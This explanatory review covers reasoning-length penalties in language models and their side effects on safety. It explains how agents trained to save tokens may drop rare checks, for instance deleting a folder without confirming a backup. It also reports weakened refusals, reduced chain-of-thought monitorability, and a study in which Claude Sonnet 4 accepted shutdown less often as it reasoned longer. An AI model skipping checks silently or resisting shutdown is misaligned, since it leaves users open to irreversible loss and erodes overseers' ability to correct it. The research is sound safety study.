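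Lewis-Lim and colleagues used each method to train three small models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. On prediction and decision tasks unlike the training problems, the group-relative penalty shortened reasoning by 75 percent in one model and 65 percent in another. ThinkPrune shortened it by 42 and 29 percent in two models, and L1 by about 70 percent in one. The training therefore also shortened reasoning outside mathematics, but in most settings the shorter reasoning was less useful for predicting the model's decisions.

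### Adjusting the price during training

A fixed price is hard to set, and it may become too high or too low as the model improves. LEASH, the method that Li and colleagues developed, adjusts the price automatically. A correct answer starts at 1 and a wrong one at −1, and the reward is

$$r = \pm 1 - \lambda \max\left(0, \frac{n}{T} - 1\right)$$

where $T$ is the target length. The training program then cuts off any reward below −1, so in practice only correct answers pay for length. After each round of training, it changes $\lambda$ in proportion to the gap between the average length and $T$. With a target of 4,000 tokens, an average of 5,000 and an adjustment rate of 0.005, $\lambda$ rises by 0.005 × 0.25, or 0.00125.

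LEASH constrains average length but not accuracy, so accuracy falls if the target length is too short for the problems.

On four sets of competition mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept its accuracy while its answers became much shorter. A stronger model with 4 billion parameters lost more than five percentage points of accuracy when the target was 8,000 tokens.

| Model and target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
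|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% | 33.9% | 15,727 | 5,873 |
| 4 billion, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% | 74.6% | 19,553 | 14,428 |
| 4 billion, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% | 70.1% | 19,553 | 12,042 |

Adjusting the length penalty helped the small model, which was more accurate than a version with a constant penalty (33.9 against 31.5 percent) and gave shorter answers. With the 8,000-token target, the constant penalty did almost exactly as well as the adjusted one, reaching 69.9 percent accuracy with 12,072 tokens. In all three cases the average answer was longer than the target, by about 20 percent with the 12,000-token target and by about half with the other two, so a limit learned in training may not hold on new problems.

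### Charging more for easy questions

A single price per token makes a model give up on hard problems and think too long about easy ones. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, vary the price with difficulty. They sample 16 answers to each question and treat the share of correct ones, $\hat p$, as a measure of how easy the question is for the model at that stage of training. The reward is

$$r = c\,\Big(1 + \big(\beta\,w_{hard} - \alpha\,w_{easy}\big)\,\ell\Big)$$

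where $\ell$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the answer's length relative to the rest of the group. The weight $w_{easy}$ is zero until $\hat p$ exceeds 0.75, then rises to 1 when every answer is correct. The weight $w_{hard}$ is zero until $\hat p$ falls below 0.25, then rises towards 1 as correct answers become rarer. Wu and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.2.

If the model solves a question 16 times out of 16, the longest correct answers lose up to 20 percent of their reward. If it solves the question twice, $w_{hard}$ is 0.5, and the longest correct answers gain up to 10 percent. In between, length doesn't affect the reward. CODA therefore rewards the model for using more computation on hard questions. Wrong answers always earn zero, because Wu and colleagues found that rewarding length in wrong answers made the model write more without improving its accuracy.

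The threshold at 0.75 is a little like a success floor because the model is penalized for length only on questions it usually gets right. The model still gets more reward for being right more often, but it isn't required to reach 75 percent on questions where it falls short.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with no length penalty, with a uniform length penalty, and with CODA. They tested each version on school word problems and on a hard competition, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

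| Training | Tokens, word problems | Accuracy, word problems | Tokens, AIME | Accuracy, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 803 | 92.5% | 9,618 | 25.8% |
| Uniform penalty | 245 | 92.5% | 6,715 | 22.1% |
| CODA | 104 | 92.8% | 8,863 | 25.4% |

The uniform penalty saved tokens on both tests but lowered accuracy on the hard one, as the theory predicts. CODA saved more tokens on the easy test and kept nearly all the accuracy on the hard one. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.7-point accuracy gap between the uniform penalty and no penalty is about one problem. Averaged over eight tests, CODA used 21 percent fewer tokens than training with no penalty and was slightly more accurate.

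To compare the five rewards, suppose a model gives four correct answers to a problem, with lengths from 1,000 to 6,000 tokens.

| Method | Setting | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | cap of 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L1 | target of 2,000, $\lambda = 0.0002$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Group-relative (Kimi) | $\beta = 0.2$ | 1.1 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
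| LEASH | target of 2,000, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| CODA | $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Only the group-relative penalty and CODA favor the 1,000-token answer over the 2,000-token one. This difference matters to a designer who wants the model to use as little computation as possible.

Other methods penalize some kinds of reasoning more than others. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, noticed that wrong answers contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a model rechecking its work. They penalized these words as well as length, and shifted weight between the two penalties according to how many such words an answer contained. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 53.1 percent shorter, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. The word penalty depends on a list, so a model that rechecked its work in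 other words would be penalized only for length.

In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) trained a small classifier to label each passage as reasoning, calculation or a change of approach. They cut the length penalty by 10 percent for reasoning passages and raised it by 10 percent for exact repetition. Answers became 3.13 percent shorter than with an existing token-level penalty, and accuracy stayed at about 62 percent. The existing method already penalized length, so the 3.13 percent is only the further reduction from the labels and the repetition rule.

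### Training on the value of computation

De Sabbata and colleagues took their reward directly from Russell and Wefald's theory. Let $x$ be a question, $y$ its correct answer and $z$ a chain of thought. The reward for the chain is

$$\log P(y \mid z, x) - \log P(y \mid x) - 0.1\,n$$

The first two terms measure how much more likely the model is to give the correct answer with the chain than without it. The last term is a penalty for the chain's $n$ tokens. In each of five rounds, the model writes four chains for every question and then trains on those that score above the average for that question.

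The program compares only chains for the same question, so the second term is the same for all four and can't affect which ones score above average. The scores differ only because of the chains' lengths and the probability each gives to the correct answer. To score as well as a chain ten tokens shorter, a chain must make the correct answer about 2.7 times as likely. The theory compares thinking with acting immediately, but the program compares longer thoughts with shorter ones, unless one of the four chains is empty.

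De Sabbata and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama models and compared them with the same models trained by STaR, an earlier method that keeps every reasoning chain that ends in a correct answer.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
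| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

Compared with STaR, the value-of-computation reward reduced token use by 23 percent in the smaller model and 32 percent in the larger one. The gains in accuracy are less certain, because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. The trained models also used fewer tokens on questions they could already answer without reasoning, by up to half in the smaller model, so they had learned to vary how much they reasoned and not only to write less. However, these chains were at most a few hundred tokens long, while current reasoning models often write tens of thousands.

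### DeepSeek's effort setting

DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, used a price of this kind to train DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model that it released to the public in September 2026. The prompt contains an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100, and higher levels ask for more thorough reasoning. During training, DeepSeek added this penalty to the reward for each answer:

$$-\min\left\{C_{max},\; k(b)\,\frac{n}{N}\right\}$$

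Here $n$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $N$ is a reference length, and $C_{max}$ is the largest deduction that any answer can receive. The price $k(b)$ falls exponentially as the effort level rises:

$$k(b) = k_0\,\exp\left(-\frac{b - b_{min}}{\tau}\right)$$

At the lowest effort level used in training, $b_{min}$, the penalty on length is $k_0$. Each increase of $\tau$ in the effort level divides the penalty by $e$, or about 2.7. DeepSeek trained the model at only a few effort levels and compared answers only with others to the same problem at the same level, so the model learned a different balance between accuracy and length for each level.

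DeepSeek explains the exponential price with a simplified model. Suppose $p(n)$ is the chance of solving a problem after $n$ tokens. The best length is where

$$p'(n) = \frac{k(b)}{N}$$

For any penalty per token, the best length of reasoning is the point where one more token would raise the chance of success by exactly the amount of the penalty. If the benefit of each extra token decays exponentially, the best length increases linearly with the effort level, and it increases faster on problems that take longer to solve.

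The effect is clearest with the formula $P(n) = 1 - e^{-n/s}$, where $s$ is a task's difficulty, and a starting penalty of 0.00005 per token. Raising the effort level by $\tau$ cuts the penalty to about 0.000018.

| Difficulty $s$ | Tokens at first | Success at first | Tokens after raising effort | Success after raising effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% | 4,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 6,900 | 50% | 16,900 | 82% |
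| 20,000 | 0 | 0% | 20,000 | 63% |

Higher effort makes little difference on the easy task, but on the hardest task the agent goes from not trying to succeeding more than half the time.

DeepSeek's tests of the real model broadly fit this pattern. Raising effort from 25 to 100 made answers 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. On the 2026 AIME, the average answer grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. On MathArena Apex, which has unusually hard mathematics problems, the average grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100, and accuracy rose from 25.3 to 65.6 percent. On GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions, accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

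Customers can set the effort level to "low" (50), "high" (75) or "max" (100). DeepSeek reports that levels between 60 and 80 achieve most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens. None of the three settings guarantees a particular chance of success. The "low" setting puts a higher penalty on each token, so the model may give a worse answer to a hard question.

Effort was a weaker guide to accuracy when the model worked as a coding agent, editing files and running programs over many turns. DeepSeek tested it on two benchmarks with three scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Higher effort always produced more tokens, but in most of the six combinations accuracy stayed flat or dipped at some intermediate settings. From effort 25 to 100, the share of tasks solved rose from 66.0 to 74.2 percent on one benchmark and from 82.4 to 90.6 percent on the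 other. DeepSeek's main account describes a steady improvement on software tasks, which fits these overall gains better than the individual curves. DeepSeek notes that the simplified model may fail for agents because their runs vary in number of turns and the effort instruction can directly change the model's strategy.

### Where the price stops

The deduction can't exceed $C_{max}$, so tokens beyond a certain length add nothing to it. DeepSeek acknowledges that its stopping condition doesn't apply there. For example, if each token added 0.00005 to the deduction and the maximum were 0.5, an answer would reach the maximum at 10,000 tokens. An answer of 50,000 tokens would then lose 0.5 instead of 2.5.

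On a task with $s$ of 1,000, the best length is still 3,000 tokens, which earns 0.95 minus 0.15, or 0.80. On a task with $s$ of 10,000, the agent would stop at 6,900 tokens without the cap and earn about 0.15. With the cap, it does better by reasoning for 50,000 tokens, which gives it a 99 percent chance of success and earns 0.49. For these numbers, reasoning past the cap is the better choice once $s$ exceeds about 3,700, so the price no longer limits reasoning on harder tasks.

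A model would learn to write past the point where the deduction stops growing only if it sometimes wrote answers that long during training, and the limit on its output length would still apply. Li and colleagues limit the deduction for a good reason, to keep an occasional very long answer from disrupting training. But a designer who wants the deduction to restrain an agent's search can't rely on one that stops growing.

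DeepSeek also trained the model to lead a team of agents, and for this it penalized time instead of tokens. It estimated how long each piece of work took, found the sequence of dependent steps that took the longest, and penalized the duration of that sequence. Two agents working in parallel for ten minutes incurred a penalty for about ten minutes, although they did twenty minutes of work. The reward also included a bonus for delegating. Teams solved more tasks than single agents at every deadline DeepSeek tested. On one programming benchmark with an eight-hour limit, teams solved 30 percent of tasks and single agents solved 20 percent. The time penalty made the agents faster but gave them no reason to use less computation in total.

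## Does paying for reasoning produce shortcuts whose failures ordinary tests miss?

An agent that minimizes computation while meeting a required level of success has no reason to keep any computation that doesn't raise its measured success. It drops waste, but it also drops checks for dangers that are too rare to affect the score.

Suppose an agent deletes old folders from a company's server on request. Before deleting a folder, it uses 200 tokens to check that another copy exists. One request in 1,000 concerns a folder with no other copy. The designer tests the agent on 500 requests drawn at random. The chance that none of them concerns such a folder is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61 percent. In that case the agent scores the same with or without the check, and uses less computation without it.

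A longer test is more likely to include the danger, but the designer would need about 3,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. Even then, one failure wouldn't be enough to make the agent keep the check. If the floor is 0.95 and the agent otherwise always succeeds, it can fail on 5 percent of requests. It could drop fifty checks like this one, each guarding against a different 1-in-1,000 danger, and still meet the floor. The floor counts the permanent loss of a folder the same as any other failure, such as failing to delete one.

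A price per token can lead the agent to drop the check even if the designer measures success perfectly. At the price of 0.00005 used earlier, the check subtracts 0.01 from the agent's score on every request and raises the chance of success by only 0.001. The agent would keep the check if the designer counted a lost folder as 100 ordinary failures, because the check would then add 0.1 per request.

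Under a success floor, the designer could add a second floor for that outcome and test it on requests that all concern folders with no other copy. As in the earlier calculation, 59 successes in a row would be enough to show that the agent meets a floor of 0.95 on such requests. Its overall rate of losses would then be at most one in 20,000. Showing this with random requests would take about 60,000 of them. But the designer has to know about the danger beforehand to write the test.

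### What developers watch while they shorten reasoning

Developers do notice shortcuts that lower accuracy. *PACE* (2026) describes a method that shortens reasoning by different amounts on different questions. When its developers removed this adjustment from a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 9.8 percent on one set of math problems and 12.9 percent on another. They concluded that the model had shortened its reasoning indiscriminately across questions, and they kept the adjustment.

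Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, take more precautions. They penalize length only on problems the model has just solved in all eight attempts, and only in answers longer than the median of those eight. They also stop training when validation accuracy begins a sustained decline. These precautions guard against drops in measured accuracy, but they can miss rare errors. If skipping a check made the model wrong once in 1,000 attempts, it would still solve all eight 99.2 percent of the time, so the length penalty would apply as usual.

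*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes software that makes a model less likely to write words that introduce a check, such as "wait", "however", "double-check" and "verify". This reduces waste, because models often recheck correct work repeatedly. But a model may write "verify" before a necessary check as well as before a useless one, and if a test never includes the danger that the necessary check would catch, both look useless.

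Developers also choose what to measure. *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a 2026 paper on training with an adaptive length penalty, reports answers 28 percent shorter in one model and 40 percent shorter in another, with accuracy at most 2.5 percentage points lower. One limitation it states is that it tested only reasoning tasks, not tasks that depend less on the chain of thought.

### Shorter reasoning and harmful requests

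In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models whose reasoning had been shortened, some by other developers and some by the team itself, and compared each with its original version on four tests. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and a second model, Llama Guard 3, judges whether each response is safe. AgentHarm contains 176 harmful tasks that require several steps and tools. FaithEval tests whether a model admits that the accompanying text can't answer a question. MMLU-ProX measures accuracy on general questions in 29 languages.

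Zeng and colleagues made the widest comparison on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the table, L1 trains a model to match a requested length, and TokenSkip leaves out less important tokens. Zeng and colleagues trained the variant in the last row themselves. Higher numbers are better in every column except the second.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognized | Multilingual accuracy |
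|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| "Be concise" in the prompt | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues' variant | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

After L1 training, the model responded unsafely to 40 more of the 400 harmful requests, while its multilingual accuracy improved and it became better at recognizing unanswerable questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have considered the training a success. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The rise in harmful agent tasks is weaker evidence, because the test is smaller and its score depends on whether the model can finish a task as well as whether it attempts one.

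The damage was different in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. L1 training barely changed its responses to harmful requests, though only 21.5 percent of those responses had been safe before training. But the share of unanswerable questions it recognized fell from 51.0 to 34.6 percent, while its average reasoning on them shrank from 1,125 tokens to 395. A safety property that survives shorter reasoning in one model may therefore not survive it in another.

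Llama Guard makes mistakes, but probably not enough to explain the ten-point drop. Zeng and colleagues had people judge 513 of the responses, and the human judgments matched Llama Guard's 90 percent of the time.

Zeng and colleagues trained their own variant on pairs of responses in which the shorter one was also the better one, teaching it to prefer the shorter. The pairs came from general collections of human and AI preferences, not only from mathematics. On two standard mathematics tests, the variant used 19.3 percent fewer reasoning tokens and was as accurate as the original. Its safe responses to harmful requests fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10 for L1.

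However, the variant used only 5 percent fewer tokens than the original on the harmful requests, compared with 19 percent for L1. Its reasoning became slightly longer on two sets of hard competition problems. The variant may have done less damage partly because it shortened the reasoning less. Zeng and colleagues also note that they didn't separate the effects of the training data and the training method.

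### Is the length penalty to blame?

Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the losses. Retraining may overwrite the parts of the network that hold its safety training, or shorter reasoning may give the model less opportunity to reconsider a harmful request. Only the second explanation would mean that reasoning less caused the damage. Their results show no simple relationship between reasoning length and safety.

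| Original model | Change | Tokens per harmful request | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 682 → 553 | 68.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Be concise" in the prompt | 682 → 880 | 68.8% → 63.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner, a length-reducing method | 1,718 → 847 | 64.2% → 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Merging by simple average | 1,378 → 224 | 71.5% → 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Merging by the TIES method | 1,378 → 439 | 71.5% → 64.0% |

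Merging combines the weights of two or more models. A simple average of the weights produced a model that used 84 percent fewer tokens on harmful requests and responded safely more often. Instructing a model to be concise required no retraining and made it reason longer on these requests, yet its responses became less safe. So neither shorter reasoning nor retraining accounts for all the changes in safety.

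Retraining can do this kind of damage by itself. *Self-Jailbreaking*, a 2025 paper, cites several earlier studies in which training on harmless data unrelated to safety weakened models' refusals. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary chat models with versions that developers had trained to reason, using rewards for good reasoning, examples of reasoning or the outputs of a stronger model. Under neutral instructions, the average toxicity score of the models' text rose from 17.7 percent to 31.4 percent with reinforcement learning and to 41.9 percent with training on examples. Teaching a model to reason at length is the reverse of what L1 does, and it changes the model more than shortening its existing reasoning does. The comparison therefore shows only that retraining could explain Zeng's results.

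Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the causes in *When Thinking Backfires*. They retrained eight open models on school mathematics problems and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. Training on worked reasoning raised the rate by 5.27 percentage points, while training on the same text with the reasoning replaced by simple copying changed it by −0.05 points. The increase therefore came from something in the reasoning, not from retraining on mathematical text as such.

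Yan and colleagues then looked for habits that saved effort, such as confirming a first guess without re-examining it, relying on familiar options, and following only part of an instruction. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the training solutions into two sets of similar length, one with these habits added and one with them removed. On average, harmful compliance rose by about 15 points after training on the solutions with the habits and by about 2 points after training on those without them. The results varied widely between models. After training on solutions without the habits, harmful compliance fell in five of the eight models but rose by 29 points in Mixtral-8x7B. In the smallest model, the habits made almost no difference.

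Yan and colleagues note that these habits neither lead to wrong answers nor contain harmful information. A mathematics score can't detect them, so an agent that minimizes computation would adopt them if they saved tokens. But GPT-4o-mini put these habits into the training solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that a length penalty teaches them, only how far the damage can spread if a penalty does teach them.

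A direct test would train the same model twice on the same problems for the same number of steps, once with a length penalty and once without, and compare how safely the two versions respond to harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues compared L1 only with the model before training. Kini and colleagues had no version with a length penalty, and Yan and colleagues changed the content of the reasoning instead of penalizing its length.

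Studies of accuracy have included this control. The experiments on CODA, the method that penalizes reasoning more heavily on easy questions, included a model trained without any penalty. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, a 2025 paper on models that answer questions about sound, compares training with and without a penalty for overthinking. The model trained with the penalty reached a peak accuracy of 77.1 percent using 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, compared with 76.5 percent without the penalty. Neither comparison shows what happened to refusals.

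### When less reasoning is safer, and when it isn't

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning made models' answers worse. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it has. With little or no reasoning, every model they tested was almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent, because it kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers.

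In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. Showing it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, so ordinary tests can miss the harm from too much reasoning as well as from too little.

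DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70 to 30 percent, on fruit questions with five distracting statements. But Gema and colleagues compared the shortest and longest of five answers to each question. A confused attempt may be both long and wrong, so the result doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence because they varied how much reasoning they asked that model for. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may handle such distractions better.

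*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tests agents whose tools return misleading or irrelevant information. In most of its scenarios, models that reason before answering were less robust than models that don't, because they often invented explanations that made the bad information seem sensible. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to judge between them, not simply because the reasoning is longer.

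A token penalty would help when further reasoning makes the answer worse. According to the theory of metareasoning, a step that makes the answer worse on average has negative value even before counting the compute it uses, so a well-designed agent would stop there without a penalty. The penalty makes stopping more likely in an agent that can't tell which steps are harmful.

The effect of more reasoning on safety depends on the request and the model. Gema and colleagues asked models how they would feel about being turned off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its responses that accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent. For OpenAI's o3, that share rose from 72 to 76 percent. They found no clear trend on most of their other safety questions. Yan and colleagues found that turning reasoning off made all four Qwen3 models they tested less likely to comply with harmful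 requests. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful compliance fell from 23.1 to 7.6 percent, but its accuracy on mathematics also fell, from 42.9 to 11.7 percent.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, a 2026 paper, reports that models responded more safely at higher reasoning effort when they had to piece together a harmful request from a long text. Across different text lengths, the share of safe responses was 27.0 percent at low effort, 64.6 percent at medium and 80.4 percent at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning but produced a smaller gain than going from low to medium. The models weren't retrained between settings, so training can't explain the difference. At low effort, they probably failed to recognize the harmful request.

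These results fit together if some safe responses need little reasoning and others need a lot. A model that recognizes a harmful request immediately can refuse it in a few words. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) found that refusals from Meta's Llama models were only 5 to 6 percent as long as their normal responses. A penalty on tokens does not discourage such refusals and may even favor them. When the harm is hidden, as with the folder that has no other copy, the model has to use more tokens to find it, which the penalty discourages.

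This distinction makes L1's ten-point loss on HarmBench harder to blame on the length penalty alone. The harmful requests in HarmBench are explicit, so the model could have refused them without much reasoning. This suggests that retraining caused at least part of the loss. The test that hides requests in long texts would be better for a model trained under a length penalty, because it is closer to the danger that the theory predicts.

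Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, studied ways to reduce the memory a model needs, such as storing its weights less precisely, rather than penalties on reasoning. The compressed models often produced fewer harmful responses to attacks, but mostly because they had lost the ability to carry out the request, though they still tried to comply. A test that counts only successful harm can therefore make a weaker model appear to have better values.

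### Problems unlike the training data

Graves's network, which failed on lists longer than its training examples, may have learned only how much computation those examples needed. Results for language models are more encouraging. Li, Duo and colleagues applied their penalty only to mathematics problems, then tested the model on seven benchmarks that also covered science questions, general knowledge, instructions, code and logic puzzles. Its responses became 22 to 42 percent shorter, and its scores changed by −1.7 to +3.7 points. The largest gain was in code, where the model had previously lost points because about 18 percent of its responses ran over the length limit. Since that gain came from fitting within the limit, it is weak evidence of the quality of the shorter reasoning.

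*Hint Tuning* (2026) found a different pattern. Its method also trained a model to write shorter reasoning on mathematics, but on code and science problems the model went back to reasoning at length and kept its accuracy. Telling a model to stay within a budget shortened its reasoning on every subject and lowered its accuracy on science. A designer would want the first behavior, which saves computation on familiar problems and uses more on unfamiliar ones.

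But the model can do this only if it can detect that a problem is unfamiliar. A code question looks different from a mathematics question, but the request to delete a folder with no other copy looks like the other 999 requests, and the agent dropped the check that distinguished them.

Tests that make small changes to the input don't settle this either. *Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?* (2025) tested two compression methods on prompts with rewritten paragraphs and substituted characters. Both methods still worked, but the changes didn't alter the right response. A check matters most when a small difference in the request does alter it. The paper also describes research on the robustness of such methods as still limited.

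### Making the check count

If the agent drops checks because they don't affect its score, the designer can change the score so that they do. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models Under Compute Constraints*, a 2025 paper, describes training that does this. The training starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with L1 and gives it requests from a safety dataset, each with an instruction to think for a number of tokens between 0 and 4,000. The reward combines the length penalty with a safety score from Llama Guard 3, so reasoning that makes a response safer can add more to the reward than the length penalty subtracts.

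The reward covers only harms that the safety dataset contains and that Llama Guard detects. In the sample that Zeng and colleagues had people check, Llama Guard classified 308 responses as safe, but people judged 20 of those unsafe. A model trained this way would earn no reward for using tokens to avoid responses like those 20.

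## Does shorter reasoning hide more from the people checking it?

A designer who can't test for every rare danger can still read what the agent wrote before it acted. If the agent that deletes old folders usually writes that it has found another copy, a reader can notice when it stops writing this. A penalty on every token discourages such sentences. A 20-token sentence explaining why the agent is skipping a check doesn't make the agent more likely to succeed, so it has no more reason to write the sentence than to do the check.

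In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and 39 colleagues, many of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argue that written reasoning gives people a rare opportunity to oversee AI systems. They recommend research on chain-of-thought monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious so that someone can block or review the action.

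Such monitors can work partly because models need to think out loud on hard tasks. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models, does a limited number of steps in sequence for each token, so it has to write down intermediate results to do more. Models often think out loud on easier tasks too, without needing to. A length penalty mainly threatens this optional thinking, because a model can drop it and still answer correctly. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty might make a model skip important steps, but they did not test this. They also note that some dangerous actions, such as deleting a folder, take little reasoning.

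OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal. But a decline from one generation of models to the next can have many causes, so this one is weak evidence about the effect of length penalties.

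### What a reader can do with the reasoning

Nobody can directly compare a model's written reasoning with the computation inside its network, so researchers test the reasoning's *faithfulness*. This is how well the reasoning lets an observer predict the model's decisions on related inputs.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give an example of an unfaithful explanation. They asked GPT-5.2 to choose for a self-driving car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When they swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who had believed its explanation would have expected it to continue straight again.

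To turn this idea into a number, they use a second model as a predictor. It sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_{without}$ and $a_{with}$ are the shares of correct predictions, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{a_{with} - a_{without}}{1 - a_{without}}$$

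NSG is the improvement in predictors' accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. With Olmo3-7B, an open model, predictors were right 64.2 percent of the time without the model's reasoning and 77.9 percent with it. The reasoning therefore added 13.7 of a possible 35.8 percentage points, an NSG of about 38 percent. An NSG of 100 percent would mean that predictors who saw the reasoning were never wrong, and a negative NSG means that the reasoning misled them.

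How much an explanation reveals depends on who reads it. In the terms of *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation because running them gives the same outputs, but a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them.

Inconsistent answers also limit the score. If a model answers "yes" to the same question in 60 percent of attempts and "no" in the rest, nobody can correctly predict its answer more than 60 percent of the time, however honest its reasoning. Researchers estimate this ceiling by asking the model each question repeatedly and measuring how often it gives its most common answer.

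*Monitorability* is how well a monitor reading the reasoning can detect a given property of the model's behavior. One way to test it is to add a cue to the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, and then ask the monitor whether the cue influenced the model. The difficulty is that the model might have given that answer anyway. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the cued answer with the cue and $p_0$ the probability without it. Then the cue is responsible for at least a share $R$ of the cued answers, where

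$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

A good monitor should flag at least that share. If it flags a share $f$ of the cued answers, its score is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{f}{R}\right)\sqrt{t_0\,t_1}$$

where $t_0$ is the share of responses it correctly leaves unflagged when there is no cue, and $t_1$ is the same share when there is a cue but the model gives a different answer. Suppose the cue raises the probability of an answer from 0.2 to 0.6, so $R$ is two thirds. A monitor that flags half of the cued answers gets 0.75 for detection. If it never raises a false alarm without the cue ($t_0 = 1$) and raises one in 19 percent of the other cases ($t_1 = 0.81$), its final score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores zero.

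### Fifteen shortened models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used both measures on models they had trained from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with ThinkPrune's cap, L1's requested length or Kimi's group-relative penalty. They tested the L1 models with requests for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes five shortened versions of each original.

The faithfulness test uses seven decision tasks from Mayne's study. In six, the model reads a description of a person and makes a prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave. In the seventh, it decides whom a self-driving car should spare. The similar questions are real records from the same datasets, such as another patient who differs only in having a higher genetic risk.

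| Version | NSG, Qwen3-8B | NSG, Qwen3-4B | NSG, Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group-relative (Kimi) | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions, including all five based on Qwen3-4B. But in Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning by 42 percent without reducing faithfulness, and the group-relative penalty shortened it by 65 percent and raised faithfulness by about three points. Information that helps an observer can therefore fit into far fewer tokens than the original model uses.

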